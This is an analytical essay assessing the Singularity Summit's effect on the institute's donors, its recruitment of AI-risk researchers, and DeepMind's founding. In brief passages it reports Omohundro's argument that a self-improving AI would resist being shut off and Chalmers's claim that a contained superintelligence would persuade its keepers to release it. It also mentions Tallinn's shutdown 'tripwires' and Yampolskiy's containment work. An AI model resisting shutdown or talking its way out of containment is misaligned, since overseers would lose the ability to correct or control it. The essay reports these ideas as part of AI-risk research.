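| Jaan Tallinn | a donor by February 2011; $1,631,447 in all | Yudkowsky's blog posts | came another way, then took part |
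| Edwin Evans | $639,196 in all | the institute's writings on AI | none known |
| Brian Cartmell | $75,000 in 2007; $146,700 in all | unknown | none known |
| Rob Zahra | $123,000 in 2007 | unknown | none known |

The lifetime totals come from MIRI's *Top Contributors* page and an older version of the same list. They include gifts made long after the last Summit, so they give only a rough idea of how much each donor gave the institute between 2006 and 2012.

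### Thiel and the matching drives

The institute raised much of its money through matching drives. Thiel's first drive ended before the Stanford Summit and raised $200,000, including his match. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists organising that Summit among the stated uses of the money, so the donors helped pay for the first conference.

A larger drive, for $400,000, followed in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) says the money was for long-term research and names Thiel as the backer. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quotes a supporter, presumably Thiel, who pledged $200,000 and offered another $50,000 if half the challenge was matched within 45 days. That deadline fell in June, well before the September Summit. Thiel's recorded gift for 2007 was only $125,000.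 The drive may have fallen short, or he may have paid the rest in another year.

In 2008 Thiel and other donors promised the institute two dollars for every dollar spent on Summit registration, so on paper each dollar of ticket sales brought in three. But the Summit raised those extra two dollars only if the donors would otherwise have kept them. Thiel had supported fundraising drives in 2006 and 2007 that weren't tied to ticket sales, so he probably would have given something in 2008 anyway.

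Thiel gave his reasons for backing the institute in an interview between sessions of the 2007 Summit, which Reason published as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he looked for causes that could benefit everyone but would take 20 to 40 years, too long for a company. He thought governments and universities neglected them too, perhaps because they were too unconventional. In 2006 he had also pledged $3.5 million in matching funds for anti-ageing research. He was the Summit's master of ceremonies that weekend but did not mention it among his reasons, and someone with his interests could easily have backed the institute without a conference.

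At this stage Thiel was giving the Summit more than he got from it. The 2007 event opened with a party at his San Francisco home for about 100 people from the technology world. He could also introduce the institute to wealthy people without the Summit. In late 2010 he invited potential donors to hear from eight unusual organisations, including the institute and Singularity University. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* reports that his foundation offered to match up to $1,000 per guest for each group. The reporter guessed that 200 people were there. If each had given the institute $1,000, it would have received $400,000, half of it from Thiel's foundation.

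The best case for the Summit is that it kept Thiel involved, because the institute depended heavily on him. The staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, of which $250,000 (36% to 50%) came from Thiel. If speaking at the Summit and meeting its audience made him 10 percentage points more likely to give $250,000 in a given year, that would be worth an average of $25,000 a year, slightly more than the $22,000 the Summit may have lost in 2010 once staff time is counted. The 10 points are invented, and Thiel never said that the conference affected his giving. But because he gave so much of the money, even a small effect on him could have mattered more than the ticket sales.

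### Tallinn

Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, said in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, an interview at a conference on effective charity, that the idea of an AI that keeps improving itself persuaded him most. He had first read about it on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he started LessWrong. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, recalled meeting Tallinn eight years earlier, around the time Tallinn spoke at a Summit event. The Summit may have strengthened his ties to the institute, but he credited the blog with convincing him.

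Tallinn also checked the argument himself before he became a supporter. The staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal, and had found none. In the 2018 interview, he compared this kind of checking to finding bugs in a program, and said it had helped him judge the arguments of "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute". A famous speaker at the Summit would not have helped him much with that, although the Summit could have introduced him to people worth asking.

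Karnofsky had not known that Tallinn was a supporter, and said that a conversation with him might change his mind about the institute. They spoke by telephone in May 2011, and both men edited the notes (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The notes begin with the question of whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI safer. Tallinn replied that he knew little of the institute's research. He said its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place, and that it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He also said the Summit was valuable as a venue for discussing and spreading these ideas.

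This is real support for the Summit from one of the institute's most important donors. If the institute's main achievement was to point out a problem, an event that told hundreds of people about that problem each year was close to the centre of its work. But Tallinn praised the Summit in one sentence, after the point about Friendly AI. When Karnofsky asked whether the institute should raise awareness or develop tools, Tallinn said that tools were clearly more valuable. He gave the example of "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it started to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky doubted that this team could build such tools so early and asked whether it should concentrate on awareness instead, but Tallinn still wanted the team to try to build them.

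He also thought that the institute had enough money for its existing work, and that with more it should look for ways to expand the search for answers. So he approved of the Summit, but he wanted any extra money to go to research.

Tallinn helped the institute with his reputation as well as his money. He said in 2018 that he had lent his reputation to arguments that people would not otherwise have taken seriously. He gave the example of Huw Price, a philosopher with whom he co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Price had heard the arguments many times, but began to take them seriously because someone with a practical reputation in software did. If the Summit had kept Tallinn from losing interest, it would deserve some credit for this too. However, Tallinn said he gave promising groups some seed money, then gave more if they grew and became productive. By that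 rule, the institute's later work would have done more to keep him than an annual conference.

### The other four

Cartmell and Zahra are the donors whose link to the conference is hardest to determine. Together with Thiel, they gave $323,000 in 2007, which *SIAI*, the outside review of the tax returns, describes as most of the institute's public support that year. They may have attended the 2006 Summit and then decided to give, but they could equally have responded to the matching drive in May or heard about the institute through friends. Fight Aging! reported that the institute already shared major donors, volunteers and fundraising locations with the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on longer lifespans. In such a small circle, a rich supporter of one would probably have heard of the other without going to a conference.

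Evans came to the institute through its writings about AI, according to a comment by Muehlhauser under *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 LessWrong post on the institute and Singularity University. He has given $639,196 in all, and MIRI was still thanking him by name in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. He may well have gone to Summits, but Muehlhauser did not mention them in explaining how Evans came to the institute.

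That leaves Kagan, whom Muehlhauser named in July 2012 as one of the people the Summit had brought in. Kagan's $26,500 is less than 1% of what the six donors are known to have given. It would have covered one loss as large as the estimate for 2010, but not two. He also sat on the board, and a good board member can be worth more than his donations. Muehlhauser did not say what Kagan contributed on the board, or whether he might have found the institute without the Summit.

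Kagan was probably not the only donor who came through the Summit. Thousands of people attended over the seven years, and some of them must have donated to the institute. But Muehlhauser was answering a critic who doubted the value of the institute's work, so he had every reason to choose his best examples. If the Summit had brought in someone who gave about as much as Evans, he would surely have said so.

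### Was LessWrong a better source of money?

The staff attributed some other donations to the visiting fellows programme, which they told Karnofsky in February 2011 had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". Over a full year, that would mean nearly $180,000. They may have overcounted, since a fellow who gave money might already have been a supporter. In the same conversation, they credited the Summit with no donations.

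At least one name fits their account of the programme. Henrik Jonsson co-wrote a paper that *SIAI* lists among the work of the institute's fellows in 2009, and a Henrik Jonsson is on MIRI's older list with gifts of $54,525, about twice Kagan's total. Living and working with the staff for months presumably gave people a much better sense of the institute than a weekend in an audience of several hundred did.

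In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute singled out the rationality community, which had formed largely around LessWrong, as a "critical" source of funding. When it called the Summit a growing source of funding, it most likely meant ticket income, since it also mentioned a profit. So the institute's leaders seem to have seen LessWrong readers as donors and the Summit as a business that might make some money.

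The plan gives no figures for the rationality community, and "critical" can't have meant that it supplied most of the money. Thiel alone had provided more than a third of the previous year's income, and he had started giving three years before LessWrong existed. Tallinn, who read Yudkowsky's posts, fits the description better. So does Jonathan Weissman, a LessWrong member who has given $251,290, though he could have heard of the institute elsewhere first. Muehlhauser also estimated that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story brought in a fifth or a quarter of the summer 2011 drive. These cases are scattered, but they involve far more money than anyone has traced to the Summit.

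Donations rose during the Summit years, but the rise is not good evidence that the conference brought in donors. *SIAI* found that public support had grown steadily, with a marked increase from 2006, the year of the first Summit. The reviewer attributed the increase to new gifts from big donors, and Thiel, the biggest, had begun giving before the first Summit.

Later growth in donations is also hard to interpret. Staff told the reviewer that 2010 looked like the best year yet for both the amount given and the number of donors. But 2010 was also LessWrong's first full year, and by August 2011 the site had over 100,000 visitors a month, whereas Summit attendance had not grown since 2006. LessWrong's growing audience is the more natural explanation for the growth in donations, but it is not conclusive, because most visitors to a website never give anything, and each Summit could have added a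 few new donors to those from earlier years. The institute held a Summit every year from 2006 to 2012, so that period has no year without one for comparison.

Many donors may also have needed more than one influence before they gave. Suppose someone reads LessWrong for a year, meets the staff at a Summit and then gives $5,000. If they would not have given without both, LessWrong and the Summit each made a difference of $5,000, and adding the two together would count the gift twice. If they would have given after reading LessWrong anyway, the Summit gained the institute nothing, even if the donor remembers deciding there.

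*SIAI* gives a small example of a donor whom the Summit influenced only in part. Its author had never given to the institute when he began his review in 2011. He became interested in supporting it after reading about the visiting fellows and a rationality course, and another LessWrong post prompted him to look up the tax returns. He expected the Summit to have lost money. When he found that it seemed to pay its way, he counted this as a particular success and decided to donate more than he had first pledged. The Summit helped to raise money from someone whose interest had started elsewhere, because it made the institute look well run.

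The conference could also put donors off. In the discussion under *The Singularity Wars*, a past donor was "delighted" that the institute had given up the Summit, and found it bizarre that the institute had given stage time to people who did not really agree with it. This donor expected to give more now than if the institute had kept the conference.

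## Did the conference bring researchers to AI risk?

The best example is David Chalmers, a well-known philosopher of mind who spoke at the 2009 Summit in New York. The invitation led him to write a long paper on the intelligence explosion, which drew replies from philosophers, AI researchers and others. But the idea had interested him since the early 1990s, and he never joined the institute's staff. Most of the institute's own researchers whose route there is known came through its writings or through communities that Vassar built.

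### Why Chalmers wrote the paper

Chalmers wrote in the first footnote of *The Singularity* (2010) that he was "spurred to think further about these issues" by the invitation to speak at the Summit. He thanked many people at the event for discussion, and Vassar and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, for comments on the paper.

He gave a longer history in a 2012 reply to critics, also called *The Singularity*. He first thought about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. In 1996 he argued on Australian television that one was possible, and a year later he came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website. He doesn't mention writing anything on the subject in the twelve years between then and the Summit.

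So the Summit didn't persuade Chalmers that the subject mattered, but it probably got him to write about it. He might have written the paper eventually without the invitation, or in response to a letter from Vassar. MIRI later credited Vassar, rather than the Summit, with building the relationship. Their influence is hard to separate, because Vassar was running the institute and could offer Chalmers a large audience and a deadline.

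### What Chalmers argued

Chalmers wanted to state the argument precisely enough that anyone who rejected it would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There will be AI, probably within centuries.
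2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. There will therefore be AI++ within centuries, or not much longer.

Every step of the argument has the same exception. Something such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to go ahead may stop intelligent beings from using their ability to build other intelligent beings. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

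For the first step, he argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. He also argued that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, deliberate engineering should be able to produce it faster. The second step depends on people reaching AI by a method they can improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce geniuses. A computer program or a learning algorithm is usually much easier to improve.

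The explosion happens in the third step, which depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is proportionally better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one. But if a 10% gain leads only to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never goes much above 21%, and there is no explosion. Chalmers thought the thesis plausible but had no conclusive argument for it.

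He then discussed how people could make this go well. One approach is to give the first machines the right values and hope that they pass them on. He warned that an AI that valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence could not be expected to keep people alive in the long run. He referred readers to the institute's web document *Creating Friendly AI*, which he said covered most of these issues in much more depth.

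The other approach is containment. Chalmers proposed building early AI inside a simulated world and studying it there before letting it affect the real one. He had already mentioned simulated environments in his talk, according to the Popular Science report *Singularity Summit 2009*. In the paper he argued that perfect containment is impossible, because observing the simulation lets information out, and an AI++ that could talk to its keepers would work out how to persuade them to release it. He still thought simulated worlds were worth using for earlier, weaker systems.

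Yudkowsky wanted AI whose good values could be proved to last through every later generation. Chalmers called this an ideal to aim for but thought it optimistic to expect that the first advanced AI would be built that way. He also took seriously the possibility, associated with Immanuel Kant, that more rational beings are more moral, though he leaned towards David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being can want anything at all. If Kant were right, an intelligence explosion might improve the machines' values as well. A philosopher could add something to the institute's work on questions like this.

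### What effect the paper had

Chalmers took the argument to places the institute would have struggled to reach. He lectured on it at Oxford in May 2010 (Oxford Martin School, *Lecture*, 2010) and at several other universities. At the West Point military academy, he asked whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI because of the danger. The cadets and staff thought it would not, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

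After another of these talks, at a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson, Chalmers and Uziel Awret agreed to produce a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on the subject. It grew into two issues with 26 commentaries. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) called Chalmers the first to give a detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity. As guest editor, Awret had a reason to praise the main article, but the list of contributors is evidence of its reach. By Chalmers's count, it included nine academic philosophers, among them Daniel Dennett, and eight AI researchers. About fifteen of the commentaries were at least sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion, and about ten were sceptical.

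But most of these people did not write about AI risk. Chalmers sorted the commentaries by subject, and only three were mainly about how to make an intelligence explosion turn out well. About twelve were on whether an explosion, or AI itself, would happen at all, and many of the others were on consciousness, personal identity or what the world would be like after an explosion. Two of the three authors on safety already knew the subject. Ben Goertzel had been the institute's research director, and the economist Robin Hanson had been writing about related questions since 1994. The third, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, analysed how to keep an AI confined and connected the problem with earlier work in computer security. If Chalmers's paper prompted that work, AI risk research clearly gained from it, but Yampolskiy may have been interested already.

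The institute also benefited more directly, because Shulman, one of its researchers, helped to change the mind of Chalmers, a leading philosopher, on a point that mattered to its case. In a journal commentary, Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the argument that AI must be feasible because evolution produced intelligence. The difficulty is that anyone who considers this argument must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that almost never happens. Chalmers called their discussion thorough, and partly because of this problem he decided to give the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

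Chalmers was a little disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the whole question. David Thorstad eventually examined the growth of machine intelligence at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. Chip makers kept doubling the power of their hardware between 1971 and 2014 only by spending far more on research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad concluded that the expected intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. He chose Chalmers's paper as one of the two leading philosophical defences to answer, so it was still influencing the debate fourteen years after it appeared. The Australian National University's entry for *The singularity* lists 427 citations.

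The other defence that Thorstad answered was Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom had been publishing on superintelligence since 1998 and his interest did not depend on the Summit, so philosophers would probably have met the argument within a few years anyway. Chalmers brought it to them sooner, and his reputation in the philosophy of mind made it harder to dismiss. He suggested in his paper that the argument's speculative flavour had put academics off. A philosopher without a permanent job could now cite him when proposing to work on it, although a citation count can't show how many did.

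### The other speakers

In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute named three Summit speakers who had "gone on to produce important work" relevant to its mission: Chalmers, Steve Omohundro and James Miller. The wording suggests that the work followed the Summit, which is misleading in Omohundro's case.

In his talk on 9 September 2007, Omohundro said that his company was already working on self-improving AI and that he had written a paper with the full argument and the mathematics (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). Part of the argument concerns inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving in a circle, wasting time and fuel. An AI that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws, which is why Omohundro expected it to become perfectly rational.

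*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the paper version of the talk, says such an AI would try to become more efficient and more creative, as well as protect itself and seek resources. A chess program can't win games once it is shut off, so it has a reason to resist being shut off even if its programmer never thought of the possibility. Chalmers cited this work in 2010, and the institute listed a 2010 paper with "Basic AI Drives" in its title among its main publications.

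Omohundro was on the institute's advisory board by 1 October 2007. He posted his best-known paper, "The Basic AI Drives", that November and presented it the following March at an AI conference in Memphis, as he recorded in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The Summit gave him a large audience, and preparing for it may have helped him organise his ideas. But he was already doing the research, and within six months he had a more technical audience elsewhere.

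Miller, an economist, published the book *Singularity Rising* in 2012, a year after the plan. The institute did not say which of his earlier work it meant, or whether he had been thinking about AI before he spoke, so his case isn't evidence either way on whether the Summit brought researchers to AI risk.

In its January 2013 appreciation of Vassar, MIRI named two more academics, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark. It said that Marcus now wrote about AI safety for general readers and that Tegmark's next book would have a section on the singularity. Both had spoken at Summits, but MIRI credited Vassar with building these relationships and did not mention how they began. Tegmark may have been the larger gain, because in 2014 he, Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies. Tallinn had also spoken at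 Summits, so he and Tegmark may have met through one, but they also both knew Vassar and could have met without a conference.

Chris Olah, who spoke in 2012, became a leading researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. There is no documented link between the talk and his later career. Conferences try to invite promising people, so some of their speakers will do important work whether or not the conference influences them.

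Even if Miller counts fully, the institute singled out only three of the perhaps one hundred people who spoke at the first five Summits, though it might have left out some lesser cases. Still, Chalmers's paper cost the institute very little if the 2009 Summit roughly covered its expenses, and few charities of the institute's size could have commissioned anything similar.

### How the institute's own researchers arrived

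Vassar found some of the institute's staff in a New York community that, according to MIRI, he began building in 2006 and 2007. Its members had mostly known one another through internet discussions, and three of them, Shulman, Willey and Jason Murray, later joined the staff. The first New York Summit was in October 2009, so it can't have started the group, although some members may have travelled to earlier Summits in California. The community also supplied the Summits with an organizer, Willey, who ran the last three.

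After moving to the Bay Area, Vassar worked with Shulman and Anna Salamon to launch the Visiting Fellows programme. MIRI said the programme had essentially created the local community there, which then produced its own staff members, supporters and organisers. MIRI did not name them, so this is weaker evidence than the New York list. But the programme was much better suited to recruitment than a conference, because both sides had months to learn whether a fellow was good at research. Unlike the Summit, the programme had no ticket sales to cover its costs.

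Salamon spoke for the institute at the 2009 summit. Razib Khan, who reviewed the talks for Discover in *Singularity Summit 2009*, had spoken to her before and knew the institute's work, so he found her argument "not too surprising". He was one of more than 800 listeners, but his case shows that an attendee was not necessarily a new contact.

Other people came through the institute's writings about AI. *The Singularity Wars* gives a first-hand account of finding its website by chance in 2005, and Muehlhauser named Louie Helm, who later joined the staff, as another who arrived this way. Muehlhauser said that many useful people had come through the writings, "but not enough of them". In his account, Yudkowsky had trouble finding people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways", so he turned to building a community around clear thinking, and the institute went back to promoting its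 ideas about AI once enough people had gathered.

The institute had held three Summits by the time Yudkowsky set up LessWrong in February 2009, and it evidently still thought it had too few suitable people, which suggests that the Summits had not brought in enough of them. Muehlhauser did not mention the conference when he explained how the institute solved this problem. The post's author had doubted that the institute needed another way to find people, since the website had been enough to recruit him. He later concluded that LessWrong and the related work on rationality had attracted good people far more effectively, but he gave no figures, and he also thought that the work had distracted the institute from AI risk.

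LessWrong let the staff judge people by what they wrote over many months, which a conference could not easily do. Yudkowsky's essays were long and demanding, so anyone who read most of them and argued about them in the comments had already shown some patience and ability. Buying a Summit ticket for several hundred dollars showed only that a person was curious about the future and could afford to attend.

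From late 2012, MIRI also ran small research workshops, where mathematicians and programmers worked with its staff on open problems for several days. Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who both became prominent in the field, took part, and Soares joined the staff in 2014. Either of them could have first heard about AI risk years earlier and in some other way, but the workshops let MIRI work with possible researchers without holding a large conference.

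The Summit was best at reaching established academics, by having them speak. A professor could accept an invitation, meet the staff, and spend part of a year on the subject without giving up a job. Becoming a full-time researcher at a small charity was a much larger commitment, and a weekend of talks on many subjects did little to prepare anyone for it. In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute proposed a middle option, a sabbatical in which tenured professors would do research with it. That might have suited someone like Chalmers, but the institute planned to offer it only if donations grew substantially.

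## Did the conference help to start DeepMind, and which way does that count?

The Summit probably helped to start DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of its three founders, spoke at the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco. Hassabis used the trip to meet Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Without the conference they would probably still have found money within a year or two. The institute therefore gave some help, perhaps only a little, to a leading developer of the technology it feared. But the founders knew the arguments about AI risk and negotiated safety terms when they sold the company.

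### How Hassabis reached Thiel

Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, came to San Francisco looking for Thiel. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the New York Times (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023, *Ego, fear and money*). Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for the magazine 1843, writes instead that he spent the year trying to get invited to the Summit, and calls his lecture an "alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel. Hodson's 25 sources were mostly anonymous and Hassabis declined to speak to Hodson, but his quote in the New York Times supports the claim that he came to meet Thiel. The company's name and logo were already on Hassabis's opening slide, so the idea for DeepMind did not come from the Summit.

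The accounts differ more on the introduction to Thiel. Sebastian Mallaby published a biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, in 2026. According to a Substack review of it, *Book Review*, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky, but they place the meeting at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Both versions could be true if Yudkowsky made the introduction at the party. Thiel had also held a party at his home for the 2007 Summit, so Hassabis might have got in simply because he was a speaker.

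Thiel kept a chessboard in his living room, and Hassabis had once been the world's second-best player under 14. Hassabis told Thiel that the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same value. Thiel agreed to see Hassabis, Legg and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, the next day, according to Business Insider. Thiel and his venture capital firm then invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Their investment was more than Thiel's foundation has given the institute in total.

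Mallaby gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm. In a podcast interview summarised in Shortform's *#870* (2026), he said that Nosek championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end. Nosek also flew to London for board meetings. If Nosek made the decision, the chess conversation mattered less than the usual story suggests, although the firm may still have heard the pitch because of it.

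### What Hassabis and Legg talked about

Hassabis spoke about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do any intellectual task a person can. He argued that researchers had tried two poor approaches. Some wrote out rules by hand, but the brain's methods were too subtle for that. Others tried to copy the brain's wiring, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works.

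Hassabis proposed to work out the brain's algorithms and write new software that did the same jobs. Two days before the talk, he told The Kurzweil Library (*A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, 2010) that copying the brain's structure would take at least 50 years to produce AGI. He thought the hardest gap to close was between perception and concepts. A program might learn to recognise an image, but nobody had a good algorithm for learning from images what a city is. A viewer who summarised the video in *Singularity Summit speech by Demis Hassabis* (2010) highlighted the same problem. These accounts of the talk mention no danger from AGI.

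Legg presented a way to measure machine intelligence. An attendee described it in *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010) as the most interesting talk of the Summit. The test scores an AI program's performance in more than 1,000 small artificial environments, applying Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight. Legg trusted the results because different subsets of the environments gave roughly similar scores, and because a person who tried a few of them found some easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand.

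The attendee thought the test could help people prepare for advanced AI, because yearly scores would show whether programs were catching up with humans. He also worried that someone could use it to breed ever more intelligent programs by keeping the highest scorers of each generation, and that the result would almost certainly be unfriendly. Both thoughts were his own, not Legg's. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) also lists a panel on narrow and general intelligence with Legg and Yudkowsky, who may have discussed the danger there.

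### Would DeepMind have found the money anyway?

Thiel would have been hard to replace as an investor in 2010. In an interview published as Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis recalled that almost nobody was working in AI then and everyone thought it was a dead end. Successful founders tend to emphasize the doubt they faced, but Mallaby describes the period the same way. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, Thiel supplied 70% of the first money and was comfortable doing so partly because the idea was unfashionable. DeepMind was also one of his first investments outside Silicon Valley's circle, so he might not have found a London company on his own.

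Tallinn, the Skype programmer and donor, wrote in a comment under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he did not take part in DeepMind's first round. His fund invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. He might have invested earlier if the founders had been desperate, although he has not said so.

On the other hand, Hassabis had picked out Thiel a year ahead and was unlikely to give up after missing one conference. Legg already knew Yudkowsky, who had known Thiel since before the first Summit, so Yudkowsky could have made the same introduction by email. In that case the institute would still have played a part in DeepMind's founding, through Yudkowsky, but the Summit would not have.

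The founders would also have found it much easier to raise money two years later. In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy. Google soon hired all three for $44 million after an auction. By the end of that year, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind. If Hassabis had still been looking for his first investor then, he would have had plenty of people to ask, though perhaps not Thiel, who had by then stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

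So the Summit brought DeepMind's funding forward by two years at most, and more likely by a few months, if at all. A short delay could still have changed the company. Hodson suggests that DeepMind's greatest achievement may have been to hire the best researchers before the large companies were competing for them. Had the founders started in late 2012, they might have lost many of those people to Google, or gone to work there themselves. Nobody can know whether Thiel would have answered an email, or whether the three founders would have stayed together for another year without money.

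### What the founders did about the danger

The best argument that DeepMind's founding helped the mission is that it put people who understood AI risk in charge of a leading laboratory. Legg took the danger seriously when few AI researchers would say so in public. He had written about it on his blog, and in a 2011 interview with a LessWrong member he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of engineered diseases. But he belonged to Yudkowsky's circle before he spoke in San Francisco, so the Summit did not convince him.

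Hassabis held a weaker version of the same concern. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but thought AI would be safest if a single group built it. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre for this purpose. Metz and colleagues report that the founders believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. Suleyman told them he saw no contradiction in this, because the goal was to reduce the technology's harms, not to pause it. The institute's arguments had therefore given the founders a reason to build AGI themselves.

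The founders' concern did affect the sale to Google. They insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money personally but refused these terms, and they sold to Google for $650 million (Hodson gives $600 million). Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity than anything the founders said in interviews. But they had other reasons to prefer Google. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis valued Google's promise of computing power, and he turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

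Hodson reports that Google and DeepMind signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology. An anonymous source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board, which would make it less independent than under the terms Metz and colleagues describe.

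The oversight arrangement didn't last. The board first met in August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, the rocket company of Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind. Later that year Musk co-founded a rival laboratory, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, used what they heard at the meeting to "double-cross" Hassabis. The Substack *Book Review* calls the oversight plan "a complete failure", because by 2026 the committee no longer existed and Google was selling military technology to the government. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026).

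The safety terms were the clearest result of the founders' concern, and they did not last. The founders' knowledge may still have made a difference. Less concerned founders might have sold to the highest bidder without conditions, and DeepMind might have done less safety research later.

### Did the Summit speed up AI?

The Summit sped up AI only if it made DeepMind start earlier and DeepMind, in turn, sped up the field. DeepMind did produce some results early. For example, in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about ten years before most researchers had expected a machine to.

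DeepMind may have had a larger effect by prompting others to start competitors. About two years after the San Francisco party, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund. Musk explained his plan to settle Mars so that people could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He then bragged about the investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, which helped lead to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Losing the company angered Musk, which was one of his reasons for starting OpenAI.

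If the Summit made the first meeting possible, it had some part in all of this. The Mars conversation is particularly awkward for the institute, because Hassabis used an argument about AI risk to interest an investor in building AI. But each later step also depended on decisions nobody at the Summit could have foreseen. Musk might have become interested in AI without Hassabis, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's other best-known founder, had his own reasons for joining Musk.

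Much of the field's progress did not depend on DeepMind. Hinton's group in Toronto set off the competition for researchers in 2012, and a team at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind was slow to focus on language models.

Some invented figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If there was a one-in-three chance that DeepMind would have started a year later without the Summit, the average delay to DeepMind would have been four months. If DeepMind and the rivals it provoked accounted for a quarter of the field's progress, AI as a whole would have arrived about one month later. That one-month estimate could easily be several times too low if OpenAI would never have existed without DeepMind.

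Losing even one month could matter to someone who expects advanced AI to kill everybody and thinks that researchers need more time. But that harm would be small compared with the benefit of a laboratory that handled the technology safely. Nobody knows whether DeepMind will be such a laboratory, or what kind of company would have taken its place.

### What the institute's leaders have said since

DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, credits him with some of Google's success in AI because he introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. That is the journalist's view, and Yudkowsky is unlikely to welcome it, since he called the people running AI companies "crazed mad scientists" and wanted all the companies shut down, with no exception for DeepMind. He did think OpenAI's management was worse than the rest.

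Yudkowsky has elsewhere called the launch of OpenAI a disaster for humanity's chances of survival, and argued that the harm outweighs anything else the people involved have done. By that standard, even a small contribution to OpenAI's founding could outweigh the benefit of every donor and researcher the Summit brought in. He was blaming the people who launched the company, not those who had influenced them earlier. But Altman has said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", so Yudkowsky may have contributed to it through his writing as well as through DeepMind.

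Vassar, the institute's president in 2010, discussed its aims with the journalist Cade Metz in 2025, in an exchange Davis published as *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. Vassar said that everyone's goal had always been to persuade people to take a few simple arguments about AI seriously and check whether they held up. He said that he and his colleagues had never imagined that powerful people would learn of a coming catastrophe and stand back from it. DeepMind's founders did respond to the arguments, though by trying to build AGI first.

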